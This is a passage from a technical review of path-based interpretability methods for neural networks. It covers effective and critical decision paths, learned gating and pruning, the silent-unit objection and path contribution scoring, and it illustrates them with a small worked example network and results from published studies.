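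Good detection is only weak evidence that the path explains the decision. In AlexNet, detection of most attacks stopped improving once the path covered the last three layers, so the rest of the path could have been wrong without affecting the result. Gan and colleagues also tried keeping the most active units, whether or not later layers use them, and the AUC on AlexNet was only 0.03 lower than with the original effective path. Detection therefore depends largely on unusual activity near the output, which a method can detect without dividing the contributions correctly.

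*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of what an in-or-out list discards. The researchers used "fooling images", meaningless patterns that a network classifies with high confidence. Comparing effective paths hardly worked for detecting these images, with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.54 for five networks. The researchers then drew random chains of units from the same merged paths and gave the units' activations to an outlier detector, whose AUC was above 0.99 every time. The list of units on a path therefore leaves out information in their activations that is needed to detect these images.

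Zhao and colleagues explain that a confident prediction tends to produce the same path as a normal image of that class. Qiu and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.91 for unrecognisable images in AlexNet, so the failure may not occur in every case. The studies used different implementations and mostly different networks.

Chains from critical decision paths did about as well with the outlier detector as chains from effective paths, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either method. Zhao and colleagues criticise the effective path for omitting negative contributions, and mention a later method, based on program slicing, that keeps both positive and negative ones.

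### Choosing the threshold

Both θ and α are fractions of a score, not of the number of units, so the same value can keep very different shares of the units. At α = 0.8, Xie and colleagues' paths ranged from 12.8% of the units in the MNIST network to 51.9% in the ImageNet network. At α = 1, the ImageNet paths contained 98.8% of the units, and paths from different classes overlapped by 98%, so they explain almost nothing about the predictions they preserve.

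A small change in the threshold can also add a unit abruptly. In the example, the effective path gains x2 when θ passes 2/3, b2 when it passes 5/7 and a2 when it passes 3/4. Raising θ from 0.70 to 0.76 therefore increases the number of hidden units in the path from two to four, although the network and input stay the same. Relevance scores would show that these units were close to the cutoff. Reporting the path at several thresholds recovers part of this information.

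Researchers have chosen thresholds for different purposes. Gan and colleagues obtained detection AUCs of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.91 at θ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and attributed the decline at 0.9 to greater overlap between class paths. Qiu and colleagues found almost no change between 0.5 and 1 for one attack and chose 0.5 to save time and storage. These results don't show which threshold is best for an explanation, because a unit that every class needs doesn't help distinguish their paths but may still be essential to the decision. Xie and colleagues used a criterion better suited to explanation. They looked for narrow paths whose removal changes most predictions, while removing everything outside the path has little effect.

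Gan and colleagues also tested an absolute threshold, which keeps every contribution above a fixed size. This avoids sorting the contributions, and on their simulated hardware it reduced the added time for AlexNet from 12.3 to 1.2 times that of a normal prediction, with similar detection performance. But it no longer guarantees that the kept inputs account for any particular share of a unit's value. With a threshold of 2.5, the path in the example contains b1 and a1 but neither input, because x1 contributed only 2 to a1 and x2 only 1.

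### From paths to faults

Xie and colleagues designed critical decision paths to assess sets of test images. A set scores higher on their measures when its paths or activations differ from the merged training paths in more varied ways. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists these measures among several ways to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a network. DeepImportance, another of the listed methods, also uses LRP, but it groups the activations of the most relevant units within a layer instead of connecting layers.

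*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) uses the same relevance threshold, with α = 0.7, to look for the units responsible for errors. The method scores the units on each path by how often they are active when the network is wrong and when it is right. One formula, Tarantula, divides the first frequency by the sum of the two. A unit active on 60% of the misclassified images and 20% of the correctly classified ones scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The highest-scoring units in each layer form the suspected faulty path.

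To test these paths, they altered correctly classified images to activate the suspected units layer by layer, while keeping the earlier ones active. The method detected faults at a rate of 96.75% by their measure, which counts misclassified images that activate a suspected path. DeepFault, an earlier method that considers all units without using relevance, reached 89.90%.

This improvement probably came mostly from altering the images layer by layer, rather than from using relevance. A version that used the same relevance threshold but tried to activate all the suspected units at once reached only 60.61%, well below DeepFault. On MNIST, the layer-by-layer method also produced images about 1.4 to 2 times as far from the originals as DeepFault's.

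These experiments show that strongly activating the suspected units can cause errors, but not that the same units cause the network's ordinary errors. A more direct test would be to ablate or retrain those units and check whether misclassified images are then classified correctly. Another would be to plant a known fault in a network and check whether the method finds it.

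## Extracting paths by learned gates and pruning

The effective path and the critical decision path keep the units that contributed most to the output. Other methods search for a small subnetwork that gives nearly the same output as the full network. The two criteria can select completely different units.

### Distillation-guided routing

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, search for a separate subnetwork for each image. Their method, distillation-guided routing, gives every channel a gate, a number that multiplies the channel's activation. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger gate amplifies it. The network's weights stay fixed while the method adjusts the gates to minimise this loss:

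loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln(qᵢ) + γ × Σ λₖ

Here pᵢ is the full network's probability for class i, qᵢ is the gated network's, and λₖ is the gate of channel k. The first term is lowest when the gated network reproduces the original probabilities. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes every gate toward zero. The loss does not use the correct label, so the method can also explain wrong predictions.

For each image, the method works as follows:

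1. Run the full network and record its probabilities.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Take 30 gradient steps with γ = 0.05, keeping all gates between 0 and 10.
4. Consider only the steps at which the top class matched the original one, and return the gates with the lowest loss. If there was no such step, set all gates back to 1.

The channels with gates above zero form the subnetwork. Gates above 1 can make up for what the removed channels contributed. In the example network, keeping only a1 and b1 gives a logit of 6, but gates of 1.08 on both restore it to the original 7, although neither unit then has its original activation.

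The share of units kept also depends on the number of steps. While a unit's activation is zero, its gate has no effect on the output, so only the penalty changes the gate. With Wang and colleagues' step size and momentum, the penalty alone takes 29 steps to lower a gate from 1 to 0, so stopping after 20 steps would have left all such gates open.

The table shows results for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The AlexNet and ResNet-50 results come from Wang and colleagues' supplementary material. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five with the highest scores.

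| Network | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy, gated | Top-5 accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 77.21% | 78.65% |
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 88.54% | 89.99% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 89.14% | 92.58% |

Top-1 accuracy matched the full network's exactly (70.79% for VGG-16), but the fourth step guarantees this for every image, so it is not evidence of faithfulness. The top-5 results are only slightly more informative, because the loss rewards matching all the probabilities and the method can adjust about 4,000 gates to fit a single VGG-16 output.

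Wang and colleagues also compared their method with two greedy ones, which repeatedly removed the 2% of channels with the smallest weights or activations. The greedy methods kept about 89% of VGG-16's channels. But they stopped as soon as the top class changed and could not amplify the remaining channels, so they were weak baselines.

An ablation test on the original network, without gates, gives better evidence. Setting the 1% of kept channels with the largest gates to zero lowered VGG-16's top-1 accuracy by 34 percentage points. These channels make up 0.13% of the total, or five or six per image. With all the kept channels set to zero, accuracy was close to zero. Many decisions therefore depended on the channels with the largest gates, although the test did not compare them with channels chosen at random or by contribution.

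The gates also vary with image content. When Wang and colleagues grouped pictures of tench by their gates, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. Over 100 classes, people found such groups more consistent than groups based on ordinary activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%. This is evidence of plausibility, but it is weak evidence of which channels produced a decision.

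### The silent-unit objection

Khakzar and colleagues object that preserving the output does not identify the units that produced it. Removing units can activate others that were inactive, and the pruning objective favors keeping them if they help restore the output.

This is how the deliberately bad pruning procedure from the first section ended up with 69% originally silent units. At each step, it removes the active unit with the smallest absolute value of gradient times activation. Ordinary greedy pruning would remove silent units first, because their scores are zero. When distillation-guided routing started with all gates at 1, about 8% of the top tenth of VGG-16's units had originally been silent. Random starting gates produced subnetworks that differed much more from the originally active units.

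We can reproduce the problem by adding one unit to the second hidden layer of the example network:

b3 = ReLU(2·a2 − a1), with an output weight of 3

On the original input, 2·a2 − a1 is 2 − 3 = −1, so b3 is inactive and the logit is still 7. Suppose we remove a1 and b1, the units with the most relevance in their layers. Without a1, b3's activation rises to 2 and adds 6 to the logit, while b2's falls to 1 and adds 0.5. The logit is 6.5, close to the original value, but almost all of it comes from b3, which contributed nothing to the original decision.

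A sparsity penalty does not help here. Keeping only a1 and b1 gives a logit of 6, and so does keeping only a2 and b3. If the two kept units have gates λ and μ, the logit is 6λμ for either pair, so both pairs have the same loss for any given gate values. Yet one pair contains the main sources of the original logit, while the other contains a unit that lowered it and a unit that was inactive.

The starting gates can determine which of them learning finds. When all gates are 1, the derivative of the logit with respect to a gate equals the unit's gradient times its activation. The first steps therefore follow the relevance scores of the basic rule, which are high for a1 and b1, negative for a2 and zero for b3. If the gates instead start at random values of 0.2 for a1 and 0.9 for a2, b3 is active before learning begins. This probably explains much of the difference that Khakzar and colleagues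 found between the two kinds of starting gates.

The objection is therefore stronger against the criterion than against the method as Wang and colleagues ran it. About 92% of the units the method kept had been active. But an active unit can still be unimportant, and the loss does not require the kept units to do what they did in the full network.

### Telling the subnetworks apart

The simplest check is whether each kept unit was active on the original input. Other checks test how the subnetwork behaves when conditions change. The table shows several of these checks applied to the two pairs.

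| Condition | Logit, a1 and b1 | Logit, a2 and b3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pair active | 6 | 6 |
| Other first-layer unit (a2 or a1) at half its activation | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Other first-layer unit at its full activation | 5 | 0 |
| Only the pair active, input x1 = 1.8, x2 = 1.2 (full network: 7.2) | 6 | 3.6 |
| Pair removed, all other units present | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The second and third rows follow an argument from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that if the removed parts do not matter, removing them only partly should make no difference either. The paper considers learned masks very unlikely to pass this test, because the methods that learn them only test complete removal. In the example, the second pair fails the test because b3 works only while a1 is absent.

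The fourth row covers tests on a nearby input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification software to prove that a subnetwork's output stays close to the full network's over a whole range of inputs, or of replacement values for the removed units. On standard vision models from verification research, subnetworks checked only on sampled inputs could fail after tiny changes.

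Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". The weakest requires that the subnetwork contain at least one unit whose removal breaks it, and the strictest requires that no smaller subnetwork works. If a subnetwork works whenever its logit exceeds 4, both pairs in the example meet the strictest definition on the original input, because a single hidden unit gives a logit of zero. An explanation can therefore be as small as possible without being unique or correct.

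The last row shows what happens when we remove the pair itself. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes a newer gating method, DiscoGP, whose loss rewards a subnetwork if the rest of the network can't do the task without it. This loss would penalize a2 and b3, but also a1 and b1, since b3 takes over when they are removed.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended DiscoGP with a penalty on overlap with subnetworks found earlier. They found two subnetworks in GPT-2 for the task of identifying which of two people received something. Each contained about 4% of the network's connections and solved every test example, yet the two shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Removing either one lowered accuracy to about 46%, roughly the result of guessing between two names, even though more than nine-tenths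 of the other remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or each subnetwork works only when much of the rest is switched off, as the pair of a2 and b3 does.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has several mechanisms for the task. Their results show that more than one subnetwork can reach perfect accuracy. They are weaker evidence that both subnetworks operate in the intact model, because the main test sets all other connections to zero.

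Greedy pruning has a similar ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that small differences between inputs can determine which of a network's redundant parts the algorithm keeps. Two inputs may then get different subnetworks even though the model computes the answer in the same way. Some recent studies use controls that help with these problems. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) learns channel gates for each class, then measures accuracy with only the kept channels and with those channels removed. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares each learned mask with random masks that keep the same number of units in each part of the network.

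### Selecting units by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose to rank units by their contribution in the full network and keep the top ones, without optimising the output of the subnetwork. They compute contributions in two ways:

- The absolute value of gradient times activation, which in a ReLU network is the size of the unit's relevance under the basic rule.
- Integrated gradients, computed here while raising a layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 50 steps.

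In the example, both methods rank a1 first, then b1, b2 and a2. They agree because the network has no biases, so scaling down a whole layer leaves the gradients unchanged. Units a3 and b3 score zero, so any cut-off above zero excludes them from the subnetwork.

Using one photograph of figs, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximised the output of different subnetworks, each with 2% of the units. Subnetworks selected by contribution produced recognisable figs. Those from the bad pruning procedure and from randomly initialised gates produced images resembling noise, while those from gates initialised at 1 did better.

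Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had earlier selected units by their contribution to a whole class. They multiplied each filter's average activation by the size of its gradient and kept the top 10% in the last six convolutional layers of VGG-16, leaving the earlier layers intact. Without retraining, the resulting networks accepted 98.6% of the CIFAR-10 images in their class and 11.0% of the others. Pruning had removed much of the evidence against the class. Because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, about half of the images such a network accepts belong to the wrong class.

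Contribution-based selection also has limitations. In the extended example, a1 has a relevance of 7.5, but setting it to zero lowers the logit by only 0.5 because b3 compensates. Selection by contribution correctly leaves b3 out of the explanation of the original decision, but it doesn't show that b3 would replace a1.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that per-unit scores from the intact network can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main units present and once without them, and look for units whose effect grows when the main units are absent. In GPT-2-small, they started from three attention heads whose removal lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Their method distinguished the eight known backup heads from the others with an AUC of 0.941,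 compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact network.

A unit can also make a large contribution without carrying information about the particular input. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons of a small language model by their actual and estimated effects under zero ablation. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations every time. Unit a1 has this property in the example's two-input data set.

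### The pathway gradient

Khakzar and colleagues also use the selected units to make a heatmap, which they call the pathway gradient. They freeze every unit outside the path at its original activation, then compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Freezing a unit keeps its effect on later layers but stops gradients from passing through it.

In the extended example, suppose the path contains a1 and b1. Freezing a2 at 1, b2 at 4 and b3 at 0 turns the logit into 2(x1 + x2) − 1 + 2, which still equals 7. The pathway gradient is 2 for both inputs. The ordinary gradient is also 2 for x1, but it is 3 for x2 because it includes a contribution of 1 through the frozen units.

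Khakzar and colleagues prove that the frozen network is linear in some region around the input, so its gradient is constant there. This guarantee is fairly weak, because an ordinary ReLU network is also linear near almost every input, and the proof does not show that freezing makes the region larger. In the example, however, freezing does enlarge it. The full network stays linear for any change in the input smaller than 0.32, the smallest change that can activate b3, while the frozen network stays linear for any change smaller than 1.77.

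They tested the heatmaps by removing the least relevant pixels first and by remove-and-retrain. The table doesn't list any LRP rule by name, but it includes gradient times input, which is equivalent to the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks. It also includes Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. The numbers are areas under the curves, and lower is better in every column.

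| Method | Removal, ImageNet | Removal, Birdsnap | Retraining, Birdsnap | Retraining, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.043 | 0.090 | 0.242 | 0.723 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.242 | 0.741 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.243 | 0.702 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.584 |
| Pathway gradient, gradient times activation | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.117 | 0.580 |
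| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.574 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.524 |

The pathway gradient did far better than the methods that score pixels directly, and about as well as Grad-CAM. Smoothing improved it further. Song and colleagues showed that blurring a heatmap can improve retraining scores without adding information about the network, so part of the advantage in the last two columns may come from smoother maps. The removal test used only one removal order, which favours maps that avoid marking unimportant areas.

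The pathway gradient also passed the randomisation test on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images. Khakzar and colleagues contrast this with the positive-only LRP rule, which is known to fail it. The results favour their method over the basic and positive-only rules but do not show how it compares with the composites that practitioners use.

Khakzar and colleagues take the good heatmaps as confirmation that the selected units are critical. This evidence is indirect, because neither the removal test nor the heatmap shows whether the selected units could support the decision without the others. The removal test alters pixels and runs the original network, and the heatmap depends on frozen units that keep their full effect.

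### Predicting a subnetwork for each input

Selecting the top 10% of units assumes that every decision needs the same number. In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) train a second network, the generator, to choose which units to keep, and how many, for each image. It takes the activations from all layers of the classifier and returns a one (keep) or zero (drop) for each position in each channel. Its training loss is the difference between the subnetwork's and the classifier's predictions plus a penalty on the number of kept positions. Once trained, the generator needs no separate optimisation for each image.

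In the main comparison, the other methods kept the same share for every image, equal to the generator's average. The table shows the results on ImageNet, where the full networks were 99.9% accurate. The loss of confidence is in percentage points and must be an average over images that kept their predicted class, since for several methods it exceeds the share of such images.

| Selection method | AlexNet, accuracy | AlexNet, loss of confidence | VGG-11, accuracy | VGG-11, loss of confidence |
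|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 99.2% | 9.7 | 99.7% | 23.8 |
| Routing, gates start at 1 | 97.9% | 52.0 | 99.95% | 94.2 |
| Routing, random start | 97.9% | 79.0 | 99.9% | 94.7 |
| Gradient times activation | 89.5% | 92.8 | 99.9% | 95.3 |
| Random units | 0.2% | 96.8 | 0.1% | 95.3 |

The generator does better on confidence, which its loss directly rewards. Selection by contribution doesn't optimize for confidence. Distillation-guided routing does, but keeping a fixed share of units probably discards the gate values that compensated for the removed units. On VGG-11, all methods except random selection have nearly equal accuracy.

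Choosing the kept share separately for each image seems to help only a little. On CIFAR-10, the generator lost 14.4 points of confidence with per-image shares and 17.7 with one share for all images, and accuracy was almost the same.

### Class overlap and removal

Lin and colleagues also measured class overlap. On ImageNet, it was 60% for AlexNet and 58% for VGG-11, while the best other methods reached 19% and 27%. They conclude that the generator finds units relevant to the class, but this needs a comparison with pairs from different classes, because a generator that returned the same subnetwork for every image would have an overlap of 100%. The absolute values are also hard to interpret, because random selection scored 0.00%, which is lower than expected by chance unless the subnetworks are extremely small.

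The remove-and-predict test removes the selected units and runs the remaining network without retraining. For VGG-11 on ImageNet, it barely separates the generator, selection by contribution, and routing with gates starting at 1, because accuracy fell below 1% for all three at every share of units kept, from 20% to 80%.

It does set routing with a random start apart. Removing the units this method selected left accuracy at about 89%, even when they made up 80% of the network. Yet its subnetworks had preserved nearly every prediction on their own. The selected units were enough to produce the output, but the network hardly needed them, as the silent-unit objection predicts.

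Lin and colleagues then built one subnetwork per class from the units that appeared most often, and applied it to other images of that class. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy rose from 77% to 100%. They suggest that the subnetwork removes noisy units. A simpler explanation is that each subnetwork may always predict its own class, which would be enough to pass this test, as it would for Xie and colleagues' merged paths. On ImageNet, accuracy was close to zero for all methods once a unit had to appear in more than 30% of AlexNet's subnetworks, or 40% of VGG-11's, to be included.

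All these experiments used two older networks and images of only 32 × 32 pixels. Lin and colleagues also trained and tested the ImageNet classifiers on the same validation set, which explains the 99.9% accuracy. The ImageNet results may therefore not hold for images the classifiers weren't trained on.

### Evolutionary search

Zhao and colleagues, whose outlier detector appeared in the previous section, also search for paths directly. Their paths contain exactly one unit per layer. For each class, the search starts from a random path and repeats three steps:

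1. Replace the unit in one randomly chosen layer.
2. Train an outlier detector on the activations along the new path for normal training images.
3. Keep the change if the detector catches more anomalous images, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags 5% of normal ones.

After 5,000 changes, the search returns the path with the highest detection rate. Zhao and colleagues found 21 paths per class and combined their results by voting. For one type of adversarial attack on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.86 for random chains from either effective paths or critical decision paths. The evolved paths had an advantage because only their search used examples of anomalies.

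The search measures how well activations along a path distinguish normal from anomalous images. It never ablates a unit or checks whether the classifier's output depends on it, so a path can include a unit that responds to anomalous images even if later layers don't use it. The units in a path do not have to be connected. In the example network, x1, a3, b1 would count as a path, although a3 has no connection to b1.

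## Scoring whole input-to-output paths

Other methods, unlike the evolutionary search of Zhao and colleagues, measure how much each path contributes to the logit. In a ReLU network without biases, an active path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it. In the example network, the path x1, a2, b1 contributes 2 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −2.

The network has ten paths. Two run through the silent unit a3 and contribute nothing. The table shows the other eight.

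| Hidden units on the path | From x1 | From x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| a1, b2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| a2, b1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| a2, b2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The positive paths add up to 9.5 and the negative ones to −2.5, for a logit of 7. Each column adds up to an input's relevance under the basic rule, and the rows through a hidden unit add up to that unit's relevance. Relevance is therefore a net sum, so strong paths can cancel. For example, the score of −0.5 for a2 is the sum of −2, +1, +1 and −0.5.

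A simple measure of cancellation is the sum of the contributions' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum. This ratio is 1 for a1, whose paths all contribute positively, and 4.5/0.5 = 9 for a2. Cancellation occurs both before a2, where x1 adds 2 and x2 subtracts 1, and after it, where a2 lowers the logit by 1 through b1 and raises it by 0.5 through b2. Each stage alone has a ratio of 3, and the two ratios multiply to give 9.

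### From integrated gradients to paths

Multiplying the weights is enough here because the same units stay active as we scale the input down to zero. A general definition has to allow for biases and for units that switch on or off. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, derived one from integrated gradients. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* uses an equivalent definition for image classifiers and a model of the retina. The derivation has three steps:

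1. Move the input in a straight line from a reference x′ to its actual value x. The output changes by the sum, over all inputs, of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the average derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ along the line. These terms are the integrated gradients of the inputs.
2. Expand each derivative with the chain rule. It becomes a sum over all paths from xᵢ to the output, with one product of derivatives for each path.
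3. Take each term of this sum as the contribution of its path.

For a path from xᵢ through units a and b to the output y, this gives:

contribution = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × average of (∂a/∂xᵢ × ∂b/∂a × ∂y/∂b)

The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the two outputs, and those of the paths from one input add up to that input's integrated gradient. For a hidden unit, the factors before it add up to the rate at which its activation changes along the line, and the factors after it add up to the gradient of the output with respect to the unit. Multiplying these two sums and averaging the product over the line gives the refined unit score that Dhamdhere and colleagues used to rank filters. The same summation gives a score for any connection or subnetwork.

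The scores depend on the reference. Suppose we use the other input in the example's data set, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where the logit is 8. Unit a3 is active for the first half of the line and a2 for the second half, so the derivatives along their paths average half their usual size. The paths through a2 contribute −0.5, −0.5, +0.25 and +0.25, and the two through a3 contribute −0.25 each. The paths through a1 contribute +2, −2, +0.5 and −0.5, although a1 stays at 3 throughout because x1 rises by as much as x2 falls. Paths through a unit can therefore have large opposing contributions even if the unit's activation never changes, so such contributions do not prove that two opposing signals left the unit.

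### Relevance along walks

LRP can also score paths. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance that reaches a unit from all the units above it. The relevance of a single path is the logit multiplied by every share along that path. Under the basic rule, b1 has a relevance of 5, a2 gets −1/5 of it, and x1 gets 2/1 of what a2 received, so the path's relevance is −2, the same as before.

Other rules give different amounts of cancellation. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, the negative paths in the example total −0.77 instead of −2.5. The positive-only rule leaves five positive paths and no negative ones.

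In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) developed this form of LRP for networks that process graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer of such a network passes information between neighbouring nodes. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, and its relevance is the total relevance of all paths through those nodes' units. The relevance scores of all walks that start at a node sum to that node's ordinary LRP score.

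Schnake and colleagues also applied the method to VGG-16 by treating positions in the image as nodes. Each node includes every channel at its position, so a walk shows where information moves across the image but not which channels carry it. In a picture of a teapot, the walks in the third block of layers followed local edges. They converged on the handle, spout and knob in the fourth block, and on the centre of the teapot in the fifth. An ordinary heatmap does not show how the network combines these parts.

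Two tests measured faithfulness. The first added positions to an empty input to raise the class score as quickly as possible, and the second removed positions from the full input while trying to change the output as little as possible. The explanations determined the order of these changes. A walk counted toward the predicted output only if all of its positions were present, so walks could represent cases where two positions matter together. The table shows the VGG-16 results, averaged over each sequence of changes.

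| Explanation | Adding positions (higher is better) | Removing positions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 7.90 | 11.47 |
| Gradient times input, by position | 9.46 | 10.02 |
| Gradient times input, by walk | 12.03 | 7.78 |
| LRP, by position | 13.18 | 6.67 |
| LRP, by walk | 14.04 | 6.05 |

Scoring walks instead of positions improved both methods, but it helped LRP much less. In the test that adds positions, ordinary LRP's advantage over a random order was 86% as large as that of LRP walks. The choice of propagation rule therefore made more difference here than the choice between positions and walks.

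The original method needed a separate backward pass for each walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* how to avoid this when only a sum is needed. They pointed out that ordinary LRP already adds up all the paths through each unit without listing them, because it combines their relevance at every layer. A single backward pass that drops the relevance of all units outside a subnetwork therefore gives the total for the paths inside it. In the example, dropping everything outside a2 and b1 gives −2 + 1 = −1.

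### Cancellation in trained networks

*Complete Path Contribution* examines cancellation in an MNIST digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units each. One unit in the first hidden layer was active on pictures of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for 3. The unit has 16,384 paths to that logit through the two later hidden layers. The positive and negative totals over these paths were about as large as those for other logits where the unit's net contribution was substantial, so the low score came from cancellation rather than weak connections.

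The researchers repeated this analysis for all units in that layer, all ten digits and all ten logits. The cancellation ratio was roughly three times as high when they divided a unit's effect among paths as when they divided it among its connections to the next layer. Some increase was certain, because splitting a number into finer parts cannot reduce the total size of the parts. Two more networks trained from different random starting points gave nearly the same distribution.

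The choice of reference image had little effect on which paths were strongest for the unit studied most closely. The strongest paths found with a grey, white or average image generally overlapped by more than 80% with those found with a black one. The contributions of the unit's 100 strongest paths were also close to the effects of path patching, which replaces the signal along a path with the signal from another input. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, though only for one unit in a small network.

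The results were easier to interpret for a model of the mouse retina. The model has 16 channels in each of two hidden layers, so each output cell has only 256 paths between pairs of channels. In one cell, the strongest negative paths led to the same second-layer channels as the strongest positive paths, and the negative paths became active just as the positive ones peaked. This timing suggests that the negative paths sharpen the cell's response. Scores for the channels alone could not have shown which paths opposed each other.

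### Finding the strongest paths

The MNIST network has 784 × 128³ paths, or about 1.6 billion. Listing them all would be slow, and each extra layer of 128 units multiplies the number by 128.

*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake et al., 2023) presents an algorithm that finds the strongest LRP paths exactly, without scoring every path. It works backward from the output and stores only the strongest continuation from each unit. It compares absolute values, because a product of two negative shares is positive. One pass finds the strongest path. The next strongest path must diverge from this one at some layer, so the algorithm compares the best alternatives at each layer and repeats this for each further path. On one small graph, it found the top 100 paths in 3.4 seconds, while an exhaustive search took over three hours.

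This shortcut does not work for path contributions averaged along a line, because the strongest continuation at one point may be weak at another. *Complete Path Contribution* instead uses upper bounds to rule out large groups of paths. With a zero reference, the derivatives in the example are constant, so we can follow the search by hand:

1. The largest product of weights from either input to the logit is 2. No path from x1 can therefore exceed 2 × 2 = 4 in size, and no path from x2 can exceed 1 × 2 = 2.
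2. The search extends x1 first. Paths through a1 can reach 4, paths through a2 can reach 2, and paths through a3 contribute 0.
3. It extends x1, a1 next and finds two complete paths, with contributions of 4 and 1.
4. No remaining bound exceeds 2, so the path x1, a1, b1 must be the strongest.

The search never had to complete a path from x2 or through a2. When the derivatives vary, the algorithm computes a bound at each point on the line and adds up the bounds. The total may be higher than any real path can reach, which leads to unnecessary steps but never to a wrong answer. Continuing the search finds more paths.

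The search is not guaranteed to finish quickly, but in tests its running time grew at most roughly linearly with the number of paths requested. In a network with 12 hidden layers and about 10²⁸ paths, it found the top 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop, with memory use peaking at 80 gigabytes. Memory is a problem for larger models. For GPT-2-small, storing the derivatives between a single pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

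Selecting the most important units in each layer and listing only the paths among them takes less computation. In the example, keeping the top unit in each hidden layer leaves a1 and b1, which excludes the path x1, a2, b1. That path's score of −2 ties for second largest in magnitude, but the path is missed because a2 has a low net score. The same problem occurred in the MNIST network. A layer-by-layer search that selected connections had to list about 100 times as many paths as requested to include all the strongest ones, and one that selected units had to list about 10,000 times as many.

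### Whether paths are sparser than units

In the MNIST network, less than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half of the change in output. It took around 1% of the connections in a layer, or close to 10% of the units, to account for the same share. *Complete Path Contribution* concludes that the computation is significantly sparser at the level of paths.

However, the percentages are of very different totals. Ten percent of a layer is about 13 units, while 0.1% of the paths is 1.6 million. In the example, the participation number is 5.2 for paths but 1.13 for the first hidden layer, so the explanation is less sparse when we count paths.

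We should expect a low percentage of paths to account for half the output even if no active path is stronger than any other. Suppose 20% of the pixels are nonzero, 20% of the units in each hidden layer are active, and all paths through them contribute equally. Half the output then requires 10% of the units in a layer, 2% of the connections between two hidden layers, and 0.5 × 0.2⁴ = 0.08% of the paths. These figures are close to the reported ones, so we cannot conclude from the reported percentages alone that a few paths dominate. This example is not a model of the MNIST network, because real contributions vary and partly cancel.

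A second result has the same problem. To reproduce the contributions of the unit with cancelling paths to the ten logits, the fraction of paths needed was about 100 times smaller than the fraction of units needed in a later layer. But there are 128 times as many paths as units in a later layer, so the number of paths needed was about the same as the number of units.

Path explanations can still be short when the steps are channels or larger groups of units. In the retinal model, three of the 256 paths reproduced the light pattern that one cell responded to at a given moment, with a correlation of 0.95. A person can read a list that short, and it includes the order in which the channels act.

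### Testing one path in a language model

Lu and colleagues studied how an LSTM chooses between "run" and "runs" after a subject such as "boys". An LSTM is a network that processes text one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. Each step of a path was a group of 650 units that made up a whole gate or state of the LSTM.

One path, which enters the model's memory at the subject and stays there until the verb, consistently made the largest positive contribution. When no words stood between subject and verb, it accounted for 47% of the positive contribution for singular subjects and 33% for plural ones. Its share fell to 10% and 5% in sentences with a second noun in between, as in "the boys behind the tree", which had 6,946 paths. In the longest sentences tested, which had 41,561 paths, it fell to 7% and 3%.

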